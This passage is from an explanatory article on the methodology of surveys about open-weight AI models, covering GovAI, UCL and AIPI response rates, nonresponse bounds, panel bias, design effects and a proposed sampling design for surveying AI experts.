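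Schuett and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, lists none from them, though it does list one from the researchers behind another paper that The Unjournal evaluated. The Unjournal's *Did Authors Respond to Unjournal Evaluations?* (2026) counted formal written responses for only 16 of 57 papers. The evaluations also came out two years after the survey, when the researchers could have changed little about the sample.

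### Large surveys of researchers

UCL's survey of AI researchers had roughly the opposite problem to GovAI's. Its list was enormous, but only about one in 13 people answered. The gap between the lowest and highest possible results is always equal to the share of people who didn't reply:

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Gap between extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% | 45 points |
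| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 303 | 76 | 25% | 75 points |
| UCL, 2024 | About 55,000 | 4,260 | 8% | 92 points |

A bare majority in favour of open models among UCL's respondents is compatible with support from about 4% to 96% of the people invited, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. The thousands of answers make the random error tiny, but they don't reduce this uncertainty.

The extremes are unlikely, though. People who don't answer a survey distort its result only if their views differ from those of people who do, and a researcher probably wouldn't skip a long survey about AI because of one statement on open source. Distortion is more likely if enthusiasm for AI, or worry about it, makes people both more likely to reply and more likely to hold a particular view on openness.

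A broad list can also give some groups very little weight. More than three quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities, so its result is very weak evidence of what people at frontier labs think. GovAI's sample is more than 80 times smaller but is better evidence of their views, because about half of it was lab staff.

### Polls of voters

AIPI used opt-in panels for its polls on open-sourcing, and these have no comparable invitation list. A pollster can count the panel members who took a survey, but not the people who saw an advert for the panel and ignored it, so the pollster can't work out extremes like the ones above.

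Such panels also attract people who click through surveys quickly to collect a reward. These careless answers probably didn't create the low support for open-sourcing in AIPI's 2024 poll, in which 15% said yes, 56% said no and 29% didn't know. Suppose a tenth of the respondents picked one of the three answers at random. Support among the rest would be

(0.15 − 0.1 / 3) / 0.9 = 13%

and opposition would be 59%. If that tenth had all said yes, an extreme case of the agreement bias that Cruz and colleagues measured, support among the rest would be under 6%. Either way, removing them makes the public look less keen on open-sourcing.

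Pollsters who draw people at random avoid some of these problems, and in the comparison of American surveys against 40 benchmarks, their samples were the most accurate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of attitudes to AI in June and July 2026 is a recent example. It had 1,320 respondents, for whom the simple formula gives a margin of 2.7 points. The Center also reports a design effect of 1.67, which means that weighting and other features of the sample made the variance 1.67 times as large as in a simple random sample. The margin is therefore

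2.7 × √1.67 = 3.5 points

AIPI reported a similar margin of error, 4.2 points, for its June 2026 poll. Only Annenberg's margin is based on a random sample, so the similar figures don't mean the two surveys are about equally good.

Annenberg had also interviewed 1,241 of its respondents four months earlier. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% overall and by about as much among those 1,241 people, so the change can't have come from a different mix of respondents. AIPI's two polls on open-sourcing used different samples, so they can't rule that explanation out.

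Even probability panels are subject to nonresponse bias. Annenberg kept 93% of its respondents between the two surveys, but that figure excludes people who declined to join the panel. No pollster appears to have asked a probability panel about open weights.

### A representative survey of AI experts

In a comment on the Unjournal evaluations, Reinstein called for a follow-up survey that takes sample selection and question design more seriously. The hardest part would be deciding who counts as an AI expert. Conference authors are easy to list, but many lab employees rarely publish and many policy specialists have never trained a model. A workable definition might cover anyone who, in the past three years, has done one of the following:

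- published research at a leading AI conference
- trained or tested models for a company that develops them
- helped to release a widely used open model
- worked mainly on AI policy or safety

The organisers would then need a list for each group. Conference proceedings would provide the first list, and the accounts behind the most downloaded models on Hugging Face could be a starting point for the third. Lab staff would be harder to list, because companies don't publish staff lists and professional networking sites are incomplete. The organisers would also have to merge the lists, since anyone on two lists would otherwise have about twice the chance of selection.

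Drawing names at random from the merged list would produce mostly academics. To hear from enough people in the smaller groups, the organisers should set a quota of invitations for each type of employer: labs that keep their best models closed, companies that publish them, other companies, universities, and policy organisations. They should still pick people at random within each group to avoid favouring people they know.

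The survey should set quotas by people's own involvement in open models as well as by employer, because a professor may have released a popular open model, while someone at Meta may work on advertising. It should use public records to establish that involvement where possible, and ask respondents about it directly. It would also have to reach well beyond Britain and the US, because most of the capable open-weight models now come from China.

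For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, the survey would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 392

answers from each. At GovAI's response rate that means about 710 invitations per group, and at UCL's about 5,100. Some groups won't have that many people, in which case the organisers should invite everyone and accept a wider margin.

The quotas would distort the overall result unless the organisers corrected for them. Suppose people involved in open models make up a tenth of all experts but a quarter of the respondents, and 40% of them support GovAI's statement, compared with 80% of everyone else (invented numbers again). The raw result would be 70%. Counting each group according to its real size gives

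0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76%

Neither figure shows the 40-point gap between the groups, so the organisers should also publish each group's result. GovAI kept its respondents' personal details private because outsiders might have identified people in such a small sample. That risk would be much lower with nearly 400 people in each group.

The organisers should also randomly pick perhaps 100 people who didn't reply and try much harder to get answers from them, by phoning or offering payment. If most of them then responded, and gave similar answers to the people who had already replied, a low response rate would be much less worrying.

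Researchers could also send the invitations in random batches, as Annenberg did when it interviewed about half of its respondents in late June and the rest in July. If a company released a startling new open model between batches, they could compare the batches to see whether the release had changed experts' minds.
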